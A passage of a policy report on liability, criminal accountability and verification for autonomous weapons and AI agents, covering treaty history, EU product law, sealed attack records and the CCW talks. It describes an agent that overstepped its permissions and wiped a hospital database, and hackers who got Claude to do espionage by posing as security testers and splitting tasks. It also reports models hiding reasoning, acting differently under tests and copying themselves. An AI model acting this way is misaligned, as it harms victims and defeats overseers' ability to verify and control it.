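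For AI agents, the nuclear model would give the hospital one obvious defendant, the company that ran the agent, backed by an insurer. But it would also shield the developer of the underlying model from liability, and the developer is often the only one able to fix whatever made the agent enter other people's servers. Reactor builders had to satisfy a few expert customers and a national regulator, whereas a model developer may have millions of customers who cannot inspect the product.

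The nuclear conventions do not make operators pay for accidents that result directly from armed conflict, so the drafters of a weapons treaty can borrow little from them beyond the insurance requirement and the rule on which courts hear claims.

### Liability treaties that never took effect

Governments have often negotiated liability rules and then not ratified them. The Basel Protocol of 1999, on damage from shipments of hazardous waste, needs 20 ratifications and has only about a dozen. An annex to the Antarctic Treaty's environmental protocol, adopted in 2005, would make operators pay for the response to environmental emergencies that they fail to deal with. It needs the approval of every state that had a decision-making role at the time, and some still have not approved it. Only Hungary has ratified a 2003 protocol on industrial accidents that pollute other countries' rivers and lakes.

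The most successful international liability treaties cover oil spills. In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, and two years later states adopted a convention that made shipowners strictly liable for spill damage up to a cap. It took effect in 1975, and its successor covers more than 100 states. The shipping industry was already used to insurance, and oil importers finance a fund for damage above the shipowner's limit. Governments therefore accepted a rule under which shipowners, insurers and oil importers would usually pay.

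States have been more reluctant to accept liability for their own armed forces. The oil convention exempts warships. A 1962 convention on nuclear-powered ships included them, but it never took effect, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union, which had most of the nuclear fleet, joined it. The Space Liability Convention does cover military satellites, but satellites seldom hit anything on the ground, so states expected to pay little. Claims would probably be larger for autonomous weapons, which are designed to hit targets.

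This history is a reason to put any liability rule in a separate protocol. States that reject liability could then still accept limits on targets and flight time.

### War torts and strict liability for AI

The American law professor Rebecca Crootof made the best-known proposal for weapons in *War Torts* (2016). A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, so no court could convict anyone. Crootof would leave criminal law as it is and add a second category, the war tort, a serious violation of IHL for which the state pays. Malik and colleagues also read the proposal as a way to address the lack of a guilty mind by moving responsibility from the individual to the state.

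The word "violation" could exclude some victims. If the drone hit the bus because of a fault that nobody could have found, the strike would look like a war crime but probably would not be a violation, and the families would get nothing unless the treaty treated the result itself as a violation. Crootof's later article, also called *War Torts* (2022), proposes that states pay for civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts in armed conflict, which would cover the bus. This would be far more expensive, because it applies to every weapon, and a state fighting a lawful defensive war would owe money to civilians it harmed on the aggressor's side.

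A middle course would make the deploying state strictly liable only for harm to civilians whom an autonomous weapon targeted by mistake. It would not cover deaths near a correctly chosen target, which the rule of proportionality already addresses. It would cover the passengers of a bus wrongly selected as a target. It would also cover a village across the border in a country that had no part in the war, where the argument for paying is closest to the one for damage caused by satellites.

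For AI, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes strict liability for the developers and operators of systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable. Liability would also be "joint and several", so a victim could collect the whole sum from any of the responsible companies, which would then divide it among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A company could return to ordinary fault-based liability by building something weaker, narrower or more passive, so the rule would also discourage the combination Aguirre considers most dangerous.

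Joint and several liability suits the hospital better than the nuclear rule because the hospital could sue the company or the developer, and the developer would have a reason to fix the model. It is harder on small developers, who might have to pay all the damages for a customer's carelessness if the customer went bankrupt.

### What European product law covers

The European Union has gone furthest in writing rules for AI products into civil law. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and AI systems, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The 1985 directive it replaces did not mention software and left courts to decide whether software was a product.

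The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the court can consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. If a manufacturer refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely.

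The hospital cannot claim under this directive because only natural persons can. The directive also covers destroyed data only if the data was not used for professional purposes. A patient whose condition worsened because doctors could not see the records might have a claim, and so might a person whose home assistant deleted the family photographs. But the defendant is normally the manufacturer, which may not be the company that deployed the agent.

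A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made claims against operators easier. Claims would still have required fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement. The hospital therefore has to rely on national negligence law and show what a careful company would have done differently.

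### A worked comparison

How much these differences matter depends on the chance of a harmful error on one flight or task (*p*), the harm from an error (*H*), and the chance that a victim can prove fault (*q*). The operator expects to pay *p* × *H* under strict liability and *p* × *H* × *q* under fault liability.

The numbers in this example are invented. An operator's drones pick the wrong object on one flight in 200, so *p* is 0.005, and each error does $2 million of harm. Victims can prove fault in one case in five, so *q* is 0.2. The operator expects to pay $10,000 per flight under strict liability but only $2,000 under fault liability, which leaves victims to bear the other $8,000.

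Now suppose better testing would halve the error rate at a cost of $3,000 per flight. It would prevent $5,000 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. An operator that considers only its own costs will pay for it only if its expected payments fall by more than $3,000.

| Rule | Expected payment per flight, without testing | With testing | Saving | Does the operator test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
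| Fault, which victims prove one time in five | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | No |
| Strict liability, capped at $500,000 per error | $2,500 | $1,250 | $1,250 | No |
| Strict liability, but victims identify the operator only half the time | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 | No |
| Fault, with courts that always recognise carelessness and care | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | Yes |

In the second row, testing pays for itself only if *q* is at least 0.6. That row somewhat understates the incentive to test under fault liability, because it assumes that testing does nothing for the operator's defence. If an operator that tests can always show that it was careful and pay nothing, then testing saves the full amount it would otherwise expect to pay, and a *q* of 0.3 is enough. The last row is the textbook case, in which a fault rule works as well as strict liability for this decision, although in practice fault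 is hard to prove.

The two rules that work still differ in how much they discourage flying, as the economist Steven Shavell pointed out about accident law in 1980. After testing, each flight costs $3,000 and still causes $5,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the operator bears all $8,000 and will cancel a flight worth only $6,000 to it. Under a perfect fault rule, the operator bears only the $3,000 and goes ahead, while the victims bear the $5,000 of expected harm.

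The third and fourth rows show two risks for drafters. A liability cap reduces the incentive to take care, just as weak proof does. Strict liability loses half its effect if victims cannot find out whose machine harmed them, because they no longer have to prove fault but must still prove who is liable.

Armies also respond to costs differently from companies, because a finance ministry would normally pay the compensation rather than the unit that skipped the tests. A rule that covers only autonomous weapons could even push armies toward less safe ones. Suppose that crewed aircraft hit the wrong object once in 100 flights, four times as often as the tested drone, and that their mistakes cost the state nothing. The drone would be safer, but the state would pay more compensation for using it. That is a good argument for Crootof's broader version, which applies the same compensation rule to all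 weapons. Governments are unlikely to accept that version because they would also have to pay for the mistakes of crewed weapons.

### The guilty mind

Campaigners want punishment as well as compensation. In a statement to the 2016 expert meeting in Geneva, Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that without accountability the law would lose its power to deter, and victims' relatives would be denied the satisfaction of knowing that someone had been punished for their suffering.

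Courts disagree about what mental state a war crime requires. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Under its general rule, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Judges at the International Criminal Court have read those words as requiring near certainty. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a lower standard in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, holding that a reckless attack on civilians could count as wilful.

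Suppose an officer knows that a drone mistakes one tractor in five for a tank and sends it over a road that farmers use. A tractor driver's death is a serious risk but far from certain. A court following the Yugoslav tribunal's approach could well convict the officer. A conviction would be much harder under the Rome Statute, because the officer hoped to hit tanks. If nobody had measured the error rate and the officer thought the drone reliable, neither approach leads to a conviction.

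### Commanders and their subordinates

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by the forces under them. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable if he "should have known" of the crimes. The Yugoslav tribunal required more for conviction. Malik and colleagues explain that its appeals chamber, in the case of the Bosnian Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić, rejected a negligence standard and required that information actually available to the superior had put him on notice of offences.

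Malik and colleagues think the Rome Statute leaves room to argue that a commander who has read a weapon's test reports should have known what it would do. But they think Blaškić counts against this argument, since knowing what a system could do is not the same as being on notice of a crime. They add that an autonomous system may act so fast that no warning reaches the commander before the harm. The time between authorisation and attack also lets the commander deny knowing about the particular strike.

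A more basic obstacle is that command responsibility requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit one. The doctrine therefore covers only crimes by the people around the machine, such as its crew. If the crew deliberately launched the drone over a crowded market and their colonel had ignored earlier reports that they did such things, the colonel can be guilty under the doctrine. If the crew made an honest mistake, they committed no crime for which the colonel could be held responsible.

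### How wide the gap is

The classic account of the gap is the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), which argues that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow argued that it is unfair to blame the programmers if they disclosed the weapon's limits or if it has learned to behave in ways they could not predict, and unfair to blame the commander for choices the commander did not control. The machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. He concluded that using such weapons is unethical. *Mind the Gap*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch report, adds that operators would escape criminal liability because they lacked intent, and commanders because they had no guilty subordinate. Immunities, especially in American law, would block most civil suits against the military and its suppliers.

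Sparrow had in mind a machine whose choices its users cannot predict, and few weapons in service fit that description. The circling drone does what its crew configured it to do, and tests can measure its error rate. An officer who launched Sparrow's weapon would also break the December 2025 draft's ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit, and could be blamed for the launch itself. Sparrow's argument remains strong against weapons that keep learning in the field.

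Governments that see no gap in accountability say that people remain answerable for their decisions. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, an account of the American position, applies this to commanders, operators and whoever designs or approves a system. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* agrees that the legal duty lies with those who plan, authorise and carry out attacks, but doubts whether courts could hold them liable in practice. SIPRI (2022) observed that the debate had paid little attention to how people would be held liable.

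Military law partly fills the gap, because it punishes conduct that international criminal law does not cover. In the United States, for example, a soldier who neglects a duty commits an offence even if they meant no harm. But prosecutions are rare even when people make every decision. In October 2015 an American aircraft killed 42 people in an attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which its crew had mistaken for a building held by the Taliban. The military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

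Criminal law already leaves this gap open deliberately, because honest mistakes are not crimes. Autonomous weapons would widen it because more wartime killings would result from mistakes that no particular person made. Convicting people without fault would be a poor remedy. It would be better to punish what people knowingly do before the launch.

### What the text requires of individuals

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS said that states "must ensure individual accountability" for the use of autonomous weapons, in accordance with their obligations under IHL and through a responsible chain of human command. It also said that states should provide instructions, interfaces that people can understand, and training in what the weapon can and cannot do. Such training makes a guilty mind easier to prove, because an officer trained on a drone's error rate cannot later claim ignorance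 of it.

The draft created no new offence and did not mention compensation. The CCW's amended protocol on mines goes a little further by requiring states to provide criminal penalties for people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of it. A protocol on autonomous weapons could copy that clause and add an offence of knowingly launching a weapon outside the conditions approved in its legal review. For the new offence, a prosecutor would have to prove what the officer knew at launch but would not need to connect that knowledge to a particular death.

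Delegations disagreed even about whether to keep a paragraph on internal investigation mechanisms. In the United Nations transcript of the September discussion, Russia's delegate called it an attempt to interfere in states' domestic affairs and asked the chair to delete it. Pakistan's delegate replied that the word "internal" leaves each state free to design its own mechanism, and that customary law already obliges states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. Pakistan also argued that neither investigation nor individual accountability is possible without traceability and explainability, two terms the group then removed.

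Malik and colleagues propose a form of accountability that does not require finding anyone guilty. Within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon that could affect civilian infrastructure, a government would have to notify a parliamentary committee with access to classified information. The committee could question the staff who had reviewed the weapon, in closed session, and would publish a redacted summary. The proposal needs no treaty, but at most one of the oversight bodies they compared in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia could lawfully receive such a notice today, because the laws that give these bodies access to classified information often exclude current operations.

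### Crimes by an agent

International criminal law does not cover the company whose agent wiped the hospital's records, and national law may offer little basis for punishing it. Computer crime laws generally punish people who knowingly enter a system without permission, and no employee knew that the agent had done so. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which an agent with a payment card hires people through online labour platforms. Each of them may do one harmless-looking errand without knowing that the errands add up to a crime. The agent cannot have criminal intent, the hired people may have none, and the user may have asked for something legal.

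Krook proposes making users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and making it a separate offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks. Krook rejects punishing the AI agent itself as impractical.

The offence of bypassing safeguards is the soundest of these because it punishes a choice someone made. Strict criminal liability for users is much harsher. An employee who asked for a routine security check could be convicted of an intrusion in another country, and "common knowledge" changes quickly in a field where agents first made headlines for leaving their tests in the summer of 2026. Fining the company would be fairer, and the company also sets the agent's permissions. But the fine would go to the company's own government, and the hospital would still need a civil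 claim to recover its money.

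## Evidence and verification

The hospital can recover its money only if someone establishes that an AI agent wiped the database and which company was running it. Rules on human control, attribution, due diligence and compensation all depend on whether a system was acting autonomously and whose it was. Evidence that helps establish one of these facts often doesn't help establish the other.

The Zaporizhzhia drone was Russian, but the claim that it chose its own target rests on an examination of wreckage. Analysts could see that NotPetya, which did great damage in 2017, spread without anyone steering it, but the detailed public case about its makers came only in October 2020, when the US Justice Department indicted six Russian military intelligence officers. According to Malik and colleagues, the evidence included code reused from the same group's earlier attacks and infrastructure shared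 with a 2016 intrusion into the World Anti-Doping Agency. No single clue would have been enough, since hackers can copy each other's code.

Technical attribution means finding out from evidence who built, launched or directed a system, and it often succeeds only in part. Malik and colleagues distinguish identifying the state whose system acted from identifying the unit that deployed it and the commander who authorised it. There is strong evidence that the United States and Israel made Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, but no public document identifies the unit or the commander. Such evidence might be enough to hold a state responsible, but not to convict an individual.

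### Why software is harder to inspect than a warhead

Arms inspectors can seal a stock of nerve gas, take samples and come back to watch its destruction. Weapons that look alike are harder to verify, but physical measurements can help. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two had different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons.

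A drone that a pilot controls and a drone that picks its own targets can be physically identical. The physicist Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, explains that the only difference may be in the control software, which armed forces would not let outsiders read. Even if inspectors could read it and found nothing, the army could load another version the next day. A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to verify, because inspectors can see bomb bays, mounting points and guns. But about 40 countries already had armed drones by 2024 and were not going to give them up.

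*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) notes that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which include no compliance measures. States would be more tempted to break a ban on autonomous weapons, because a weapon that reacts in a fraction of a second could win a battle between equal forces. Governments therefore have more reason to fear that a rival will cheat.

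States can also use the difficulty of verification as an excuse to avoid a treaty. A US national commission on AI called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended research on the problem. Altmann recalls that verification was a major point of contention when the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. The US National Academies then studied the technical questions in two reports, but the United States still has not ratified the treaty.

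### What wreckage can show

Debris can show that a weapon could find and choose a target, if its computer and software survive. It seldom shows how the crew used the weapon in a particular attack, which matters because paragraph 25 of the 2026 elements excludes a missile that somebody locked on to one tank. The weapon's stored data might show how it was used, but an explosion often destroys the data. The side that collects the debris is also usually the side making the accusation.

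Debris is also weak evidence of who launched a weapon. Investigators may trace serial numbers to a factory or first buyer, but armies capture each other's drones, and suppliers pass them to militias. Many of the electronic parts are sold commercially.

The weapon's behaviour can provide further clues. Altmann suggests looking for reactions that seem too fast for a person, or for a swarm that splits into more groups than a realistic number of operators could control. Such behaviour is grounds for an investigation but does not prove a breach, since an operator may have approved the targets a moment earlier.

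### A sealed record of each attack

Since nobody can confirm in advance that a weapon will not attack autonomously, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking afterwards whether a person was in control. Their method works as follows:

1. The control station records the images and data that the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the commander. The army keeps this record.
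2. A computer calculates a hash of the record. A hash is a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes even one bit of the original, and nobody can reconstruct the record from it.
3. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to everyone, stores the hash with the time of the command. It also sends both to a second glass box on the weapon, which notes separately when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from an international organisation collect the hashes on regular visits.
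5. If somebody questions an attack, the army hands over the record. The inspectors calculate the hash again and compare it with the one they hold.

The command must come before the shot, and the hash on the weapon shows that the weapon was in contact with that control station. Altmann's 2024 version lets the organisation download hashes over a secure channel and request the records months later, when they no longer help an enemy. The organisation would select attacks to check, either at random or in response to suspicions.

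Random checks can be effective. Suppose a state carried out 1% of its recorded attacks without a human decision and could not fake the records. Inspectors who examined 100 randomly chosen records would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one of those attacks, and about a 95% chance if they examined 300.

The main weakness is that records can be faked. A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the record since the army sealed it, but the record may have been false from the start. For example, an officer at a console could press a button each time the software had already chosen a target, so that the record showed a human decision. Altmann acknowledges that ways of cheating still need systematic study. A state could also leave some of its weapons out of the system.

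One-way drones create another gap because the box on board is destroyed in the attack. Under Altmann's version, the drone sends its data to the control station just before impact and the station calculates both hashes, so one of the most widely used kinds of drone has no independent record on the weapon. Jamming can also break the link, so a crew that was in control might be unable to prove it.

Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief who stole the organisation's database would find only gibberish. This is true of the hashes, but the times stored with them would reveal how many attacks a state had carried out and when. Armies would probably insist on a delay before handing over these records.

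The method was meant for a treaty that required a human decision for every attack, with a few exceptions for defensive weapons. Negotiators in Geneva have mostly discussed limits on autonomous weapons that armies may use, and sealed records could work for those limits too. The crew of the circling drone would seal the tank profile, the stretch of road and the three-hour limit before launch. If the drone then hit a bus, the crew could show what they had authorised. The records would also show if an officer was approving each target after 20 seconds.

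### Registers, tests and reviews

A register would make some breaches easier to prove. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register all remotely operated weapons with the treaty organisation. Altmann takes the details from European agreements on conventional forces, under which governments exchanged photographs of their weapons and figures such as the weight of a tank and the calibre of its gun. A register would not provide reliable information about software. But if investigators found the wreckage of an unregistered drone, they could establish a breach without proving that it was autonomous.

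**Witnessed tests** can show that a weapon has a capability, but not that it lacks one. Foreign observers who watch a drone wait for an operator's command learn only that it waited with that software on that day. Tests are more useful for safeguards that a state wants to demonstrate, such as a drone disabling itself when it leaves its permitted area. Inspectors could store a hash of the tested software and later compare it with the hash of the software on drones in service. The army would not have to reveal the code, but it would have to let inspectors read the hash from the drone in a way that the drone could not fake.

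Gubrud and Altmann expected that powerful autonomous weapons would need testing on a scale that states could hardly hide. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they argue that sealed records, routine inspections and each state's own intelligence would together deter cheating. That is plausible for swarms designed to attack major weapon systems, but less so for small drones with commercial computers, which a workshop can modify and test in any empty field.

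Weapon reviews are evidence of what a state knew. Boulanin argues in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* that the cost of testing gives states a strong reason to cooperate and share information. After an accident, a shared review would also show which errors the army had found before launching the weapon. Malik and colleagues report that no state has publicly disclosed a review of an AI-driven cyber tool.

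### Tracing an agent to a person

An AI agent leaves no physical debris, but it can leave a record of its messages. To use that record, investigators need to identify the agent, the person or company behind it, and the instructions that led to the harm.

Blycha and colleagues examine the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol, through which agents communicate. They find that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether somebody validly granted it that authority. They propose an independent registry that ties each agent to a legal person, and want organisations to admit only registered agents.

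With such an identifier, the hospital could have found out within minutes which company to call. It could also have refused connections from unregistered agents, though this agent came in through an unguarded connection. A stolen identifier is weak evidence against the thief, and intelligence services would not register the agents they use for spying.

Investigators need logs to reconstruct what happened inside the company. Suppose the employee's request went to a coordinating agent, which created three sub-agents. One found the open connection and passed the address to another, which ran the program that wiped the database. For every step, a useful log would record who or what gave the instruction, its wording, the permissions that applied, the action and the time. Each entry could include a hash of the one before, so that investigators could detect a deleted entry. They could then establish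 that no person had mentioned the hospital and that the company's settings had allowed the agent to leave its network.

The harness, the ordinary software around the model, has to write this log, because the model can invent results and an agent's own account is therefore unreliable. The company holds the log, so the hospital would need a legal right to see it. Negotiators on weapons have not made this easier, because they deleted the traceability requirement from their text in September 2026.

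The model's provider may also hold a copy of many of the instructions, and the agent's operator cannot edit that copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, fraud and surveillance. The law firm note *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports that 67.3% of 832 accounts had used AI to write malware. But it points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open-source models to avoid monitoring. An operator who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no records with a provider.

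### The 2025 espionage campaign

The main public evidence in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) was the company's own records. Anthropic said it detected hackers in September 2025 using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The hackers told the model they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

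People chose the targets, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It searched networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data. People approved the move from searching to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final selection of data to take. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

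Anthropic inferred this autonomy from its records. At peak times the system made several requests per second, which is too fast for a person. It also took in far more data than it produced, which suggested that the agent was analysing stolen files rather than explaining them to somebody. This is good evidence that people did not direct each step, although Anthropic did not publish the calculation behind its percentages. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the New York Times that humans still controlled key elements (republished in The Star as *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack*, 2025).

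There is much less public evidence about who was behind the campaign. Anthropic attributed it with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but did not explain how it reached that conclusion or name the targets. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said he was unfamiliar with the report and criticised accusations made without evidence. SC Media noted that no government intelligence agency had yet publicly confirmed the attribution, but added that this did not make it wrong.

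Security specialists had a more practical complaint. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, noted that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces other organisations use to check whether the same attackers have entered their systems. Government agencies had included them in a recent advisory about Chinese espionage. Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see the logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

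Less than two weeks after the disclosure, a letter from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) treated the campaign as state-sponsored. But the letter relied on Anthropic's account, so it was not independent confirmation. Anthropic may have had good reasons not to explain how it identified the group, since doing so would help other hackers avoid detection, but a court or a foreign government would still need the evidence.

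Calling an operation "state-sponsored" also does not settle legal attribution, which requires that an organ of the state carried it out or that the state instructed or controlled it. In this case the human approvals might help, because people authorised break-ins at particular organisations and Anthropic's records may contain those decisions. A claimant would still have to connect the accounts to real people, and those people to a government. The same problem appears in a later campaign, which Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes only as "suspected" to be linked to Russia.

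### Checking computing power and checking autonomy

Researchers have worked out much more about verifying limits on the development of large AI models than about verifying limits on agents. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a government first declares what it has and does, and a verifier then checks a series of specific claims. One option is tamper-proof hardware that blocks forbidden work, which would enforce the rule as well as verify compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sorts methods by the goal of an agreement and assesses whether each is technically and practically feasible.

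Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But electricity use provides almost no evidence about autonomy, and the agent that wiped the hospital's records would have needed little computing power.

| Method | Does it detect computing power? | Does it identify the model? | Does it detect autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring electricity use and gathering intelligence on sites | Yes | No | No |
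| Hardware that blocks forbidden work | Yes | Possibly | No, unless it can also see the agent's permissions |
| Comparing a model with an approved copy | No | Yes | No, because the permissions are in the harness |
| Logs written by the harness | No | Usually | Yes, if they are complete |
| The model provider's records | In part | Yes | In part, from the speed and pattern of requests |

An agreement that caps computing power could therefore work without a means of detecting autonomy, but an agreement on agents could not. Models that copy themselves would weaken even the cap, and Blycha and colleagues cite Anthropic research from October 2026 which found that models may be able to do this without access to a data centre.

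### Agents built to follow a treaty

States could avoid some of these checks if their agents refused to break the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that generally obey their users but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty. It focuses on agents that governments use. The treaty would cover companies' agents only through national laws or a special clause.

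Suppose a treaty bars governments' AI agents from entering foreign hospitals' systems. An intelligence service tells its agent to copy files from a foreign ministry, and the quickest route runs through a hospital's server. Before taking that route, the agent would find the relevant clause and write out its possible meanings. If the clause was unclear, it could consult other rules of international law or the rulings of the treaty's tribunal. It would then estimate the likelihood of a breach. If this exceeded the risk the parties had accepted, the agent would refuse and look for another route.

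This approach is attractive because other governments would not have to read the intelligence service's orders. They would still need to know that the service used only treaty-following agents, that nobody had altered the approved model, and that later versions followed the treaty too. They would also need to rule out hidden data centres and agents that worked for the government but were nominally run by private companies. The article suggests comparing models with approved copies and connecting all the agents to a certified server, where an independent agent could audit a random sample of their legal judgements.

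There is some evidence that AI models can manage the legal work. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written submissions in a leading international law competition for students in 2025, and the judges gave them average to superior scores, though they found the substantive analysis weak. The harder objections concern trust:

- **The written reasoning may not be the real reasoning.** The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could correctly describe how to identify a customary rule, but then used a different method. In other experiments, models whose training penalised openly bad reasoning learned to hide it.
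- **The agent may favour its own side.** Models tend to give their users the answers they want, so two governments' agents could read the same clause in opposite ways.
- **Somebody may corrupt the sources.** The way parties apply a treaty affects its interpretation, so a government could flood the internet with false accounts of that practice. The pro-Russian Pravda network was producing up to 10,000 articles a day in 2025, and in tests leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time.
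- **Sub-agents may pass the buck.** Each one may conclude that its own small task is lawful and that any breach is another agent's doing.

The espionage campaign shows that the last objection is realistic. The hackers split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate, and Claude carried them out.

The article suggests that the parties test each other's agents on many cases until they agree with the results, even if nobody can confirm how the agents reached them. This would work if agents behaved in use as they do in tests, but some models have adjusted their behaviour when they recognised a test. An authenticated library of treaty documents would protect against false sources better than testing, and a tribunal with human judges could settle differences of interpretation.

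The proposal would probably help a government that worries its own agents might break a treaty by accident. It is less convincing as proof to a rival, because the government could replace the software after the inspection, a difficulty Altmann also describes for drones. According to the article, current agents are too unreliable for direct use in this role.

How soon anyone would notice a breach also depends on what the treaty requires. If agents had to deliver shared resources to another country every month, that country would notice a missed delivery at once. If the treaty banned attacks on hospitals, the victim would notice the damage but might not know that an agent had caused it, or whose agent it was. A breach inside a government's own network, such as using agents for forbidden AI research, could stay hidden for much longer.

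## Why enforcement is weak: consensus, courts and withdrawal

Proof of a breach has legal consequences only if states have accepted a binding rule, and in November 2026 the CCW's parties failed to agree even to negotiate one. Several countries that make autonomous weapons did not want new binding rules, and under the convention's procedures any one of them could block negotiations.

### How one objection stops a treaty

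The CCW's parties adopt texts about autonomous weapons by consensus rather than by vote. The chair asks whether anyone objects and adopts the text if nobody does. A delegation that dislikes the text can stay silent and then explain its own interpretation, as Türkiye did in September.

Under the consensus rule, delegations seldom have to object formally, because they say in advance what they will refuse and the others remove it from the text. This favours whichever side can accept having no agreement. If the talks collapsed, Russia would keep the legal situation it prefers, while Austria and Brazil would lose a decade of work, so they make most of the concessions.

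Supporters of consensus reply that a rule on these weapons is worth little unless the countries that build them accept it. In the UN transcript of the preparatory meeting on 8 September, South Korea's delegate asked for all major states to be part of the process. South Africa's delegate wanted a mandate to negotiate but warned that moving the subject to another forum could deepen divisions. Panama's delegate doubted that the expert group was worth its cost without a negotiating mandate, and suggested limiting it to five days of meetings if it would only repeat old discussions.

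### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The expert group's last night in September showed how large delegations can use this procedure. Segye Ilbo, relaying the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours reworking the text after the cameras went off and civil society observers left. Each country brought about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and small delegations struggled to keep up. The provisions on predictability, ethics and human review of targets were cut that night. The Post relied on anonymous sources, and neither government answered its questions, but Austria's delegate said openly a few days later that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

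In early October the United States proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument. On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, a Mexican report on the vote, lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

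Russia blocked the agenda when the CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. According to Excélsior, Russia was trying to keep the European Union from using the conference to denounce the war in Ukraine. The dispute forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, so delegations negotiated informally, without the EU and other observers.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of that week. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but other reports agree on the outcome. A clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. The wording then changed as follows:

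- **Thursday evening.** The main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegations have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- **Friday afternoon.** A new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify existing law and add rules "where appropriate". Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
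- **Friday night.** This became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, and then the same instrument without the presumption.
- **About 2:00 on Saturday.** The text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- **3:30.** "Elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

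Negotiators agreed on a final mandate under which the experts will develop an instrument by consensus and report in 2028. The experts can also recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews.

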